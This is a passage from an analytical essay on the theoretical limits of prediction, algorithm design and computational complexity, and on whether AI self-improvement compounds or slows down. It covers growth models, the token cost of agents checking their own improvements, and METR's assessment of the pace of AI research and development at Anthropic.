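Legg also shows that a predictor of about this size exists. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that never stop printing. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed enough, then predicts with the first one that agrees with the data so far. After enough data, the programs that eventually stall are excluded, and the predictor makes no more mistakes. Storing h takes only about n bits. But no program can calculate h for every n, because such a program would let us build powerful predictors much shorter than the main theorem allows.

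His last theorem shows that, for any consistent set of axioms, once n is large enough, nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. The proof resembles Chaitin's argument about elegant programs. If such a proof existed for a large n, a short program could search for it and print the predictor it describes. The program would need only the axioms, some fixed code and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. But the predictor would have at least n bits and be far more complex than the program that printed it, which is impossible. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and machine.

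Legg concludes that building very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, and that the same is true of agents that learn from rewards. That seems right for anyone who wants a proven guarantee covering every sequence up to a high complexity. Designers rarely need one, and another of Legg's results shows that only sequences that take an absurd amount of time to compute require a complicated predictor. If, from some point on, a program prints the nth bit of a sequence within 2ⁿ steps, a single short predictor can learn that sequence. This predictor is impossibly slow because it runs more and more programs for longer and longer.

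### Can a closed program gain information?

Chaitin's and Legg's proofs both use a general limit on what programs can output. Suppose a deterministic program P runs on an input x and prints y, with no other source of information. Then the instruction "run P on x" is itself a description of y, so

K(y) ≤ K(P) + K(x) + c,

where c is a small constant. A closed program can't print something much more complex than itself and its input.

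When a program repeatedly rewrites itself, anyone can reconstruct the nth version from the first version and n. A million rewrites can therefore add only about 30 bits to its complexity, enough to write down the number of rewrites and mark where that number ends. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, cites a proof by Matt Mahoney that complexity grows at most with the logarithm of n, and infers that such a program could gain very little knowledge. He also reports, as an obstacle to self-improvement, the argument that no machine can output one more complex than itself.

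Together with Legg's theorem, the limit implies that a closed program can't rewrite itself into one that learns every sequence up to a complexity far above its own. But complexity isn't the same as ability. A million random bits are extremely complex and can't do anything, while Legg's simple predictor, which always guesses 0, learns any sequence that starts with those million bits and then continues with 0s.

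DeepMind's AlphaZero shows how much a program can improve without gaining much complexity. It started with the rules of Go and random play, and practised against itself until it played better than any person. If its random numbers came from a short seed, its millions of trained weights would be hardly more complex than its training code, the rules and the seed combined. The finished player contains little new information in this sense, but nobody could have worked out the winning moves from the rules without doing the computation.

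In a related argument, Yampolskiy says that if a program can rewrite itself to solve a problem, it could already solve that problem, because the rewriting is part of the solution. This is true by definition, but it ignores the value of saving time. A program that would need a century to solve a problem directly may spend a day finding a better method and then finish in an hour.

Most real systems also take in information from outside. When AlphaEvolve measures a program's speed on a processor, the result contains information about the processor that was not in AlphaEvolve's code. Ashby made the same point about machines that learn from experience. Yampolskiy leaves open whether self-improvement needs contact with the outside world. Computing time also comes from outside, and it is the main thing Hutter's short algorithm for well-defined problems lacks.

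### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which establish a different kind of limit. Every method of search or learning does equally well when averaged over all possible problems of a certain kind. For example, a rule might predict the third bit of a three-bit string from the first two. The rule "repeat the second bit" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and wrong for the other four strings. Every other rule also gets exactly four right, because each pair of opening bits is followed once by 0 and once by 1.

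The average counts all problems as equally likely. Since very few long strings have a program much shorter than themselves, almost all of these problems have no pattern to find. Solomonoff's weights instead give simple patterns a higher probability. If all strings are equally likely, a string of a million alternating bits has a probability of 2^(−1,000,000), but Solomonoff's predictor gives it a probability of at least 2^(−100) if a 100-bit program can print it.

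Yampolskiy uses the theorems to argue that a search through all possible minds is hopeless, because nothing would narrow it down. That follows if all problems are equally likely, but the searches in earlier sections started with code written by people, a model trained on such code, or tests drawn from problems that have patterns. Sterkenburg concludes more modestly that every practical learner makes assumptions that suit some situations and not others, and he recommends working out what those assumptions are.

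Legg's theorems, which don't assume that all problems are equally likely, show that each computable predictor has at least one computable sequence it can't learn, though that sequence may never come up in practice. Neither result gives human designers an advantage. Averaged over all possible problems, people do no better than a coin toss. And if a computer could in principle simulate someone's guesses, there is a computable sequence on which every guess would be wrong.

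## What does computational complexity rule out?

The limits in the last few sections apply even to programs with unlimited time. Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time or memory computers need for the problems they can solve. Its lower bounds apply to every algorithm of a given kind, whether a person or a machine designed it.

### A limit on sorting

Suppose a sorting algorithm can learn about a list only by comparing two items at a time. Five different items can come in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and the algorithm has to treat each one differently. A comparison has two possible results, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 orders, which is too few. Seven can distinguish up to 128. In general, sorting n items takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons, rounded up, in the worst case, where n! is the number of possible orders.

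For five items a, b, c, d and e, seven comparisons are enough:

1. Compare a with b and c with d. Rename the items if necessary, so that a < b and c < d.
2. Compare b with d. Swap the names of the two pairs if necessary, so that a < b < d.
3. Find e's place among a, b and d by comparing it with b, and then with a or d.
4. Find c's place. It is less than d, so it only has to fit among a, b and possibly e. Starting with the middle one, this takes at most two comparisons.

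For sorting 12 items, the bound is 29 comparisons, because the number of possible orders, 479,001,600, is between 2²⁸ and 2²⁹, but the best possible algorithm needs 30. Sorting with 29 would require every comparison to split the remaining orders almost evenly, and a computer search by Mark Wells showed in 1964 that no algorithm can keep the splits even enough. A 1959 method by Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson achieves 30.

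In *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, Stober and Weiß (2022) proved by computer that sorting 16, 17 and 18 items takes 46, 50 and 54 comparisons, each one more than the bound. Donald Knuth had conjectured that 45 would be enough for 16 items. Their program searches through states of partial knowledge, such as "a < b and c < d, and nothing else". It can reject a state if only r comparisons are left and more than 2ʳ orders still fit. The program also works backwards from the sorted list, which reduced the number of states for 13 items from about 2 million to 255,000. The Ford-Johnson method, which dates from 1959, already reaches all three minimums, so no algorithm designed by a human or a machine can beat it at these sizes.

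A better algorithm could only slightly reduce the number of comparisons needed to sort a long list. In the worst case, sorting a million items by comparing them takes at least 18.49 million comparisons, and merge sort takes at most 18.95 million, so a better algorithm could use at most 2.4% fewer. It might still be faster for other reasons, such as using memory better or avoiding comparisons altogether. For example, a program can sort a million exam marks between 0 and 100 by counting how often each mark occurs and then writing out that many copies of each.

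### Problems that stay expensive

Some problems are expensive for every kind of algorithm. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which guarantees that computers can solve more problems when they have substantially more time. The proof resembles Turing's argument about the halting problem, with a clock added. Suppose the limit is n² steps for an input of n characters. We can write a program D whose input is the text of any program P:

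1. D runs P on P's own text for up to n² steps, where n is the length of that text.
2. If P answers yes or no in time, D gives the opposite answer.
3. If P doesn't answer in time, D answers no.

D always finishes, and its running time grows no faster than n³, including the time it spends imitating P and counting its steps. But no program that always answers within n² steps can match D on every input, because D gives the opposite answer when the input is that program's own text. The argument also works with a limit of n¹⁰⁰ or 2ⁿ steps, so some solvable problems require as much running time as we like, whoever designs the algorithm.

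D's task is as artificial as Blum's functions without a fastest program, but the theorem also has consequences for more familiar problems. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein used it to show that no algorithm can work out who wins from every position in chess on an n × n board within a fixed power of n steps. (Ordinary chess has a fixed board, so this result doesn't apply to it.)

### What nobody has proved

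For most problems people care about, nobody has proved a lower bound close to the running time of the best known algorithm. The most famous open question is whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size n, which theorists count as fast. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution that shows the answer is yes. For example, a completed sudoku is easy to check, but finding one can take a lot of trial and error. If P equals NP, some algorithm makes it easy to solve enormous sudokus, plan the best shipping routes, break modern encryption and automate mathematical proofs (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Most experts think P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

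One way to prove that P and NP are different would be to show that some function in NP needs very large circuits. A circuit is an arrangement of simple logical operations, called gates, without loops. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed that most functions need huge circuits, because there are far more functions than small circuits. Most yes-or-no functions of 100 bits, for example, need more than 10²⁸ gates. But his counting argument doesn't identify any particular function that needs so many. In 2022 Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang set a record for a specific function in NP by proving that it needs about 3.1 gates for each input bit, or roughly 310 for 100 bits. To separate P from NP, a proof of this kind would have to show that the number of gates needed grows faster than any fixed power of the number of input bits.

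We usually can't tell how much room for improvement is left. The best known methods guaranteed to find the shortest delivery route take exponential time, but no one has proved that a fast method is impossible. No one has ruled out multiplying two n-digit numbers in time proportional to n, either. OpenAI's unreviewed claim that the matrix multiplication exponent is exactly 9/4 would, if correct, be a rare exception, because it would mean the exponent can't be lowered any further.

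### Designing an algorithm is also a problem

Complexity theory can also measure how hard it is to design an algorithm. Suppose we want a circuit that returns 1 when exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1. Its truth table, which lists the output for every input, is 0, 1, 1, 0 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The circuit (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) does this with four gates, the fewest possible with AND, OR and NOT gates.

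*Learning with distributional inverters* (2021) defines the Minimum Circuit Size Problem as deciding whether a given truth table has a circuit of at most a given size. The problem is in NP because a computer can check a proposed circuit by running it on every row. Trying every circuit would solve the problem, but the number of circuits grows exponentially with the number of gates.

Theorists usually show that a problem is hard by proving that it is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The Minimum Circuit Size Problem is one of the few natural problems in NP for which nobody has found either a fast algorithm or a proof of NP-hardness, according to *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016). *Learning sums of powers of low-degree polynomials in the non-degenerate case* (2020) explains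 that such a proof is difficult partly because it would also show that some problems with exponential-time algorithms have no fast randomised algorithm that is always right. Almost everyone believes this, but it has been an open question for decades.

Other evidence also suggests that finding the smallest circuit is hard. A fast algorithm for it would let computers factor large numbers quickly, which would break widely used encryption. Even a fast algorithm would be of limited use to designers, because "fast" here is relative to the length of the truth table, which has 2⁶⁴ rows for multiplying two 32-bit numbers.

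In the partial version of the problem, some rows of the table are blank and the circuit can output anything there. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that if this version had a fast algorithm, randomised programs could solve every problem in NP quickly. Finding the smallest circuit that fits a partial table is much like finding the simplest program that fits a set of examples, which FlashFill does for spreadsheet columns. Hirahara's result therefore suggests that no method can find the simplest program quickly for every set of examples. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) gives a similar result for circuits without NOT gates, assuming that a standard logic problem takes exponential time.

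In these problems, a computer can at least try every circuit of the permitted size. General program synthesis has no such size limit and is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve it in every case. For any program P, some program meets the specification "return a number t such that P stops within t steps" if and only if P eventually stops. A synthesiser that always produced a correct program or correctly reported that none exists would therefore solve the halting problem.

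### If P equalled NP

If P equalled NP, much of algorithm design would become tractable in the theoretical sense. It would be easy to find a program of at most 10,000 bits that passes a set of tests within a time limit, because such a program is easy to check. It would also be easy to find a proof of limited length that the program is correct.

If P equalled NP, a computer could quickly find a smaller circuit that does exactly the same as a given one, if one exists. Nobody could compare two circuits with 100 input bits on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, but it is easy to check whether they differ on a particular input. If P equalled NP, a computer could therefore quickly find an input on which they differ or establish that there is none. This would make it easy to check whether a smaller circuit is equivalent to the original, and using P = NP a second time would make it easy to find such a circuit.

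Even then, the power of n might be too high for the algorithm to be usable. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is fast in theory, but for an input of 10 characters it needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps. The time hierarchy theorem and the undecidability of general synthesis would still hold.

Levin's universal search finds checkable answers as fast as the best program for the task, apart from a constant factor. If P equals NP, we therefore already have an algorithm that solves NP problems in polynomial time whenever a solution exists. The constant would probably make it too slow to be useful, so a proof that P equals NP might not help anyone design a better algorithm.

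### Worst cases and ordinary cases

NP-hardness is about the worst case. If P and NP are different, no fast algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but an algorithm may still be fast on nearly all the instances that arise in practice.

The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z". SAT is NP-hard in general, but simple algorithms solve it quickly if each condition involves at most two variables. SAT programs also routinely handle huge problems from chip design, because engineers' circuits contain a lot of structure that a worst-case instance may lack.

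Algorithms can solve far larger problems in practice than worst-case guarantees would suggest. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. Algorithms with a worst-case guarantee often can't handle even 100 places, but in 2006 a team used a program called Concorde to find a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and prove that it was the shortest. The calculation took over a century of processor time, spread across many machines.

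Similarly, in algorithm design, Ullrich and Hack found the shortest programs for sorting three and four numbers without a fast general method for finding shortest programs. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, says that AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, while encryption remains secure. Although this is a judgement rather than a measurement, it shows how little a worst-case result may predict about practice.

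### The Ingenia theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) uses worst-case hardness to argue that nobody can build a human-like mind through machine learning. In its thought experiment, an engineer can use any learning method, present or future, and draw perfect samples of human behaviour. Each sample pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer's task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of limited size that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance would.

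The standard is very low. If people might show 4 out of 100 possible behaviours in a situation, choosing a behaviour at random succeeds 4% of the time. The program only has to beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations get more complex, and the learning method doesn't have to find such a program every time.

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, whose hardness follows from Hirahara's work. Its samples consist of strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some small, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to tell which is true. The argument then goes like this:

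1. Suppose a fast learning method, M, solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give M the samples from any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run M many times and test each program it produces on new samples.
4. If one of them clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If none does, there almost certainly isn't one.
5. M has therefore solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if the usual assumptions of complexity theory are true.

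Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that systems which seem human-like are "decoys".

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to step 2. The samples in AI-by-Learning are supposed to describe human behaviour, but the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern that a fast program can generate. A method that learns from human behaviour might fail on those patterns, and so be no help with Perfect-vs-Chance. If M has to learn every such pattern, the proof works, but it only shows that no fast method can learn them all, which theorists already believed.

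To show that something must be wrong with the proof, he applies it to much easier tasks, such as learning whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof never uses any fact about human behaviour, so it would also rule out learning this task, which a program can obviously learn.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their result is a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because they gave their hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, better conditions than any real engineer has. But the proof also makes the task harder by requiring the method to work on patterns that no person would ever produce, so the result isn't such a bound.

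One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out algorithms, so their behaviour might include some of the unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy replies that people can hold only a little in memory and usually need pen and paper for a long calculation. If the data include the written steps, learning may be much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, no learner could predict the result, but this limit has little to do with building a human-like system.

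Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof. Even a correct proof would not establish the forecast about what engineers can build in the next few decades, because the theorem describes how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex and gives no figure for situations of any particular size. None of this shows that learning human-like behaviour is feasible, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does.

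Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest have kept up their wider criticism. In their 2026 article *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, they accuse AI researchers of a history of confusing artefacts with theories of cognition, or even with minds.

Guerzhoy (2026) added an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. Evolution, a physical process, produced people. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He would sooner doubt that P and NP are different. But his earlier reply suggests the simpler explanation that the general problem is intractable and the case evolution faced was not.

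### How much have algorithms improved?

Human designers face the same hardness results as machines, and their progress has been uneven. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 algorithm families, which are groups of algorithms that solve the same problem. They counted an algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case running time grew more slowly than that of any earlier one. On average, a family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

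Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone replaced an exponential-time algorithm with one whose running time grows as a fixed power of n. One example is arranging items in a search tree so that the most popular ones are quickest to find. The obvious method takes exponential time, but a method Knuth published in 1971 takes time proportional to n².

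The gains depend heavily on the size of the problem, as a comparison with the improvement in computer chips shows:

| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

These figures ignore constant factors, so they could overstate the gains. Sherry and Thompson checked this for the 65% of families where they could count the actual steps, and found almost no difference. They acknowledge that fast matrix multiplication is an exception.

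Their method can also understate progress because it covers only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer and compares them by their worst case. Concorde's success with 85,900 points would therefore not count as an improvement unless it came with a better worst-case guarantee. A family with no recorded improvement may have become far more useful in practice.

Progress on these problems has slowed since the 1970s, when designers improved 34% of the families known at the time. Sherry and Thompson suggest that this may be because some algorithms were already optimal, the easier discoveries had run out, or researchers had turned to approximate methods. They couldn't tell how much each contributed. The cause matters for machine design because a machine can't improve the growth rate of an optimal algorithm, but it might make progress where people found the search too difficult or lost interest.

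## Does self-improvement compound or slow down?

In 1965, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing, argued that self-improvement would compound. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

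Good's argument assumes, without saying so, that the gains from each redesign don't shrink too quickly. Suppose a machine designs one that is 50% better, which designs one that is 25% better, and the gains keep halving. Every machine surpasses its designer, yet none is ever 2.4 times as good as the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They argue that there may be no explosion if new ideas get harder to find or if research runs short of something that better machines can't supply.

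### Three kinds of growth

A simple model shows how large the returns have to be. Suppose a system's ability, A, measured on some scale, rises at a rate of c × Aᵖ, where c is a constant and p measures how much ability helps. A better system improves itself faster than a worse one only if p is above 0. When A doubles, the rate becomes 2ᵖ times as high, but the next doubling has to cover twice the distance, so it takes 2 ÷ 2ᵖ times as long as the one before.

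In this table, the first doubling always takes 12 months:

| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth doubling | 34 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Ability after 3 years | 5 times the start | 8 times | 68 times |
| Ability after 10 years | 26 times | 1,024 times | no value |

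With p = 1, growth is exponential. With p = 1.5, doublings get shorter so quickly that the formula gives infinite ability after 41 months. No real system can reach that, so the formula must fail before then. With p = 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the system keeps getting better at improving itself.

A self-modifying program could therefore pass all three parts of the earlier test for recursive self-improvement and still slow down. Passing the third part shows only that p is above 0, and Good's explosion needs p to be above 1. Even the lower standard is hard to meet. AIDE²'s rewritten agent, for example, had no clear advantage as an editor. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey that has not been peer reviewed, Wen (2026) concludes that some systems have become better at producing further changes in limited settings, but that nobody has yet shown self-improvement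 that reliably accelerates.

The value of p also depends on the scale. If a program's speed goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, it is growing exponentially. Measured in doublings, the same progress goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, which is linear growth. Many AI benchmarks have no natural unit, so a claim that progress on them is "exponential" may only reflect the choice of scale.

In his 2012 essay *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter made a related distinction between thinking faster and thinking better. If everyone in a simulated society ran on ever faster computers, they would notice no change in their own pace, and the outside world would seem to slow down. Their speed could explode without any of them becoming more intelligent. On the intelligence scale Hutter designed with Legg, no agent can score higher than AIXI, so intelligence can't grow without limit. But that ceiling doesn't show how far below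 it people are, and a machine could surpass them without coming close to it.

### Why it might compound

Cunningham and colleagues break p into parts, starting with algorithmic efficiency. This measures how little computing a developer needs to train a model to a given standard. By one measure, the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which can help people find still better algorithms.

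The strength of this loop is the product of the effects along it. If 1% better algorithms make models 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable models speed up discovery by 0.8%, then 1% better algorithms speed up discovery by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4% through the loop. Existing algorithms can also make new ones easier or harder to find without any help from AI. If that effect adds 0.3%, the total is 0.7%, and each doubling of algorithm quality takes 23% longer than the last. If models then become twice as useful in research, so that the 0.8% rises to 1.6%, the total is 1.1% and the doublings get shorter. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how progress that had been slowing could begin to compound.

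A company with better models earns more and can buy more processors and data, which creates further feedback loops. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), progress can also speed up when each improvement takes more work than the last, if the amount of work done in a year rises even faster. Writing, printing and computer networks all helped progress by letting people share results instead of repeating the work. A laboratory can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and software is very easy to share.

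### Why it might slow down

The best evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from outside AI. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that maintaining the historical growth in computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Growth stayed exponential because companies kept hiring more of them. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect of existing technology on new discoveries is far too weak to sustain growth without extra researchers. Studies of software and AI have found the same shortfall, though AI's own contribution to research might make up the difference.

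AI may also help with only part of the work. Suppose a calculation has two stages that take 50 days each, and AI can improve only the second. Making that stage ten times as fast reduces the total from 100 days to 55. Another tenfold speedup reduces it only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" because progress is rapid until the unimproved stage takes up nearly all the time. Some improvements also have a low limit. Code that already uses half of a processor's capacity can't get more than twice as fast on that processor.

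Experiments are probably the most important potential bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and unreleased models. A thousand automated researchers would have to share the same processors, and many would spend their time waiting. Better researchers might need fewer experiments, though. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an attempt to estimate how far research skill can replace computing, but it was inconclusive.

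Yampolskiy's survey covers physical limits as well as the information bound. By a well-known calculation, a kilogram of matter can't process more than about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. No computer is close to that limit, so we can't use it to predict whether growth will slow in the next few decades. Yampolskiy also warns that mistakes can accumulate. If a program introduces a subtle fault while rewriting itself, its successors inherit the fault and may add their own. To prevent this, a person or another system has to check each version.

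### Checking the improvements

Self-improvement is easiest when checking an answer is easier than producing one. In their 2024 paper *Mind the Gap*, Yuda Song and colleagues measured this for language models with the generation-verification gap, which is how much better a model's answers are on average after the model filters them itself.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. It then checks its own work, keeping 54 of the right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 66 answers it keeps, 82% are right, so the gap in accuracy between the kept answers and the full set is 22 percentage points. Training the model on the kept answers can make it better at producing answers like them. But the training data also includes the 12 wrong answers, which are the mistakes the model can't recognise.

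Song and colleagues found almost no gap in the smallest models. With some checking methods, the gap grew steadily with training compute. There was little or no gap on factual questions, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either. When they repeated the process, the gains stopped after two or three rounds and the model's answers became less varied. The models were much weaker than those of 2026, but the reason for the slowdown still applies to any model that has to rely on its own judgement. An outside check, such as running a program or verifying a Lean proof, avoids the problem if it tests the right thing.

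Outside checks can take a lot of compute, however. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) counted the tokens that programming agents use to improve themselves. Each agent went through 194 tasks in a fixed order, once with each of two language models, for a total of 388 attempts. The agents could learn from earlier tasks, but only their first attempt at each task counted towards their score.

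Meta-Harness rewrites the code around the language model, EvoSkill writes reusable instructions, and RRSI is the restricted search described earlier. Zhang and colleagues compared these three methods with an agent that learns nothing and one that keeps a short note. The second agent rewrites its note after every four tasks, using its recent failures, but doesn't test whether the new version is better.

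| Method | Tasks solved, out of 388 | Tokens, in millions | Checking, as a share of self-improvement tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 207 | 932 | none |
| Short note | 225 | 951 | 0% |
| Meta-Harness | 217 | 2,553 | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 210 | 3,036 | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 209 | 2,727 | 93.6% |

The last column excludes the tokens that the agents used on the tasks. With those included, checking accounts for roughly half of all tokens for Meta-Harness and three-fifths for RRSI. Over half of Meta-Harness's self-improvement tokens also went to versions that no later task used.

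The short note solved the most tasks, but only eight more than Meta-Harness, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they need to repeat the runs and try other task orders. The note also relied on free feedback from the benchmark about which tasks the agent had failed. EvoSkill cost so much partly because Zhang and colleagues adapted it to keep retesting old versions on recent tasks, whereas the original uses a fixed set of test questions.

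The task sequences were also short, and an improvement that takes many tokens to develop can be worthwhile if people use it for long enough. On one set of 89 tasks, Meta-Harness used 578 million tokens on self-improvement and saved fewer than 2 million on the tasks compared with the agent that learned nothing. It would need about 400 such sets to save as many tokens as it used, although it also solved seven more tasks. The experiment shows that checking can take more tokens than doing the work, but the shares depend heavily on the methods and the setting.

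### What the companies' figures measure

Anthropic has published several easily confused figures on how much its models contribute to its research. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, but its share of the design work may have been smaller. In 1957, FORTRAN's compiler wrote all of its users' machine instructions, although the users still designed the programs.

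The amount of code is slightly more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code a day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that each researcher's output has therefore at least doubled, if a line of code is as useful as before and no wordier. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Anthropic's staff give much higher estimates. In informal polls in October, users of the newest internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, in The Indian Express, reports that this was double the figure from a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. In May, it had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small,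 poorly framed staff survey. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the figures came from ratings by Anthropic's own models. In June, the company had reported that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but was still much worse at choosing goals. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had the same weakness.

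### Is progress really faster?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure how quickly the models themselves are improving, which none of these figures shows. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, examined unreleased models' scores and data on computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 people.

One analysis concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a warning from the analysis that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as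 before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic's own recent estimates were also lower than METR's. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and later at about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku estimate because it includes newer, unreleased models.

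METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Most of that help came from people using AI as an assistant, and a smaller part came from fully autonomous research. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

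The estimate could be too high if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, or if the index measures skills that don't carry over to messier work. Salvaggio stresses the second possibility because companies train their models directly on problems with checkable answers. The estimate could be too low if automation has sped up research even more in the most recent months.

Outsiders can do little to settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster.

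NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says that Anthropic invited METR, which takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free tokens and access to their models. Salvaggio's description of the report as "commissioned by Anthropic" might wrongly suggest that Anthropic paid for it. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had a financial interest in appearing to make fast progress. But Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result was not simply what they had hoped to find. A modest acceleration at Anthropic seems likely to me, but the factor of two is much less certain.

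### Faster, but not yet self-sustaining

Even a true doubling would not show that self-improvement compounds. METR asked whether progress had become faster while Anthropic was also adding people and computers. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI could keep speeding up progress without more people or computers.

They estimated that this requires each extra point on the Epoch index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough figure for the period since programming agents appeared is 9%. If doubling research productivity doubles the pace of progress, then after ten points, with no extra people or computers, progress would slow to about 60% of its original pace. Research would be 1.09¹⁰, or about 2.4, times as productive, but it would need to be 1.15¹⁰, or about 4, times as productive to maintain the original pace, because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

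Cunningham and colleagues published this in September, before METR's assessment, and based the 9% on AI engineers' reports of their own productivity. They call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the return has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. That acceleration could also be narrow, because AI might get rapidly better at optimising algorithms without improving as much at other valuable work.

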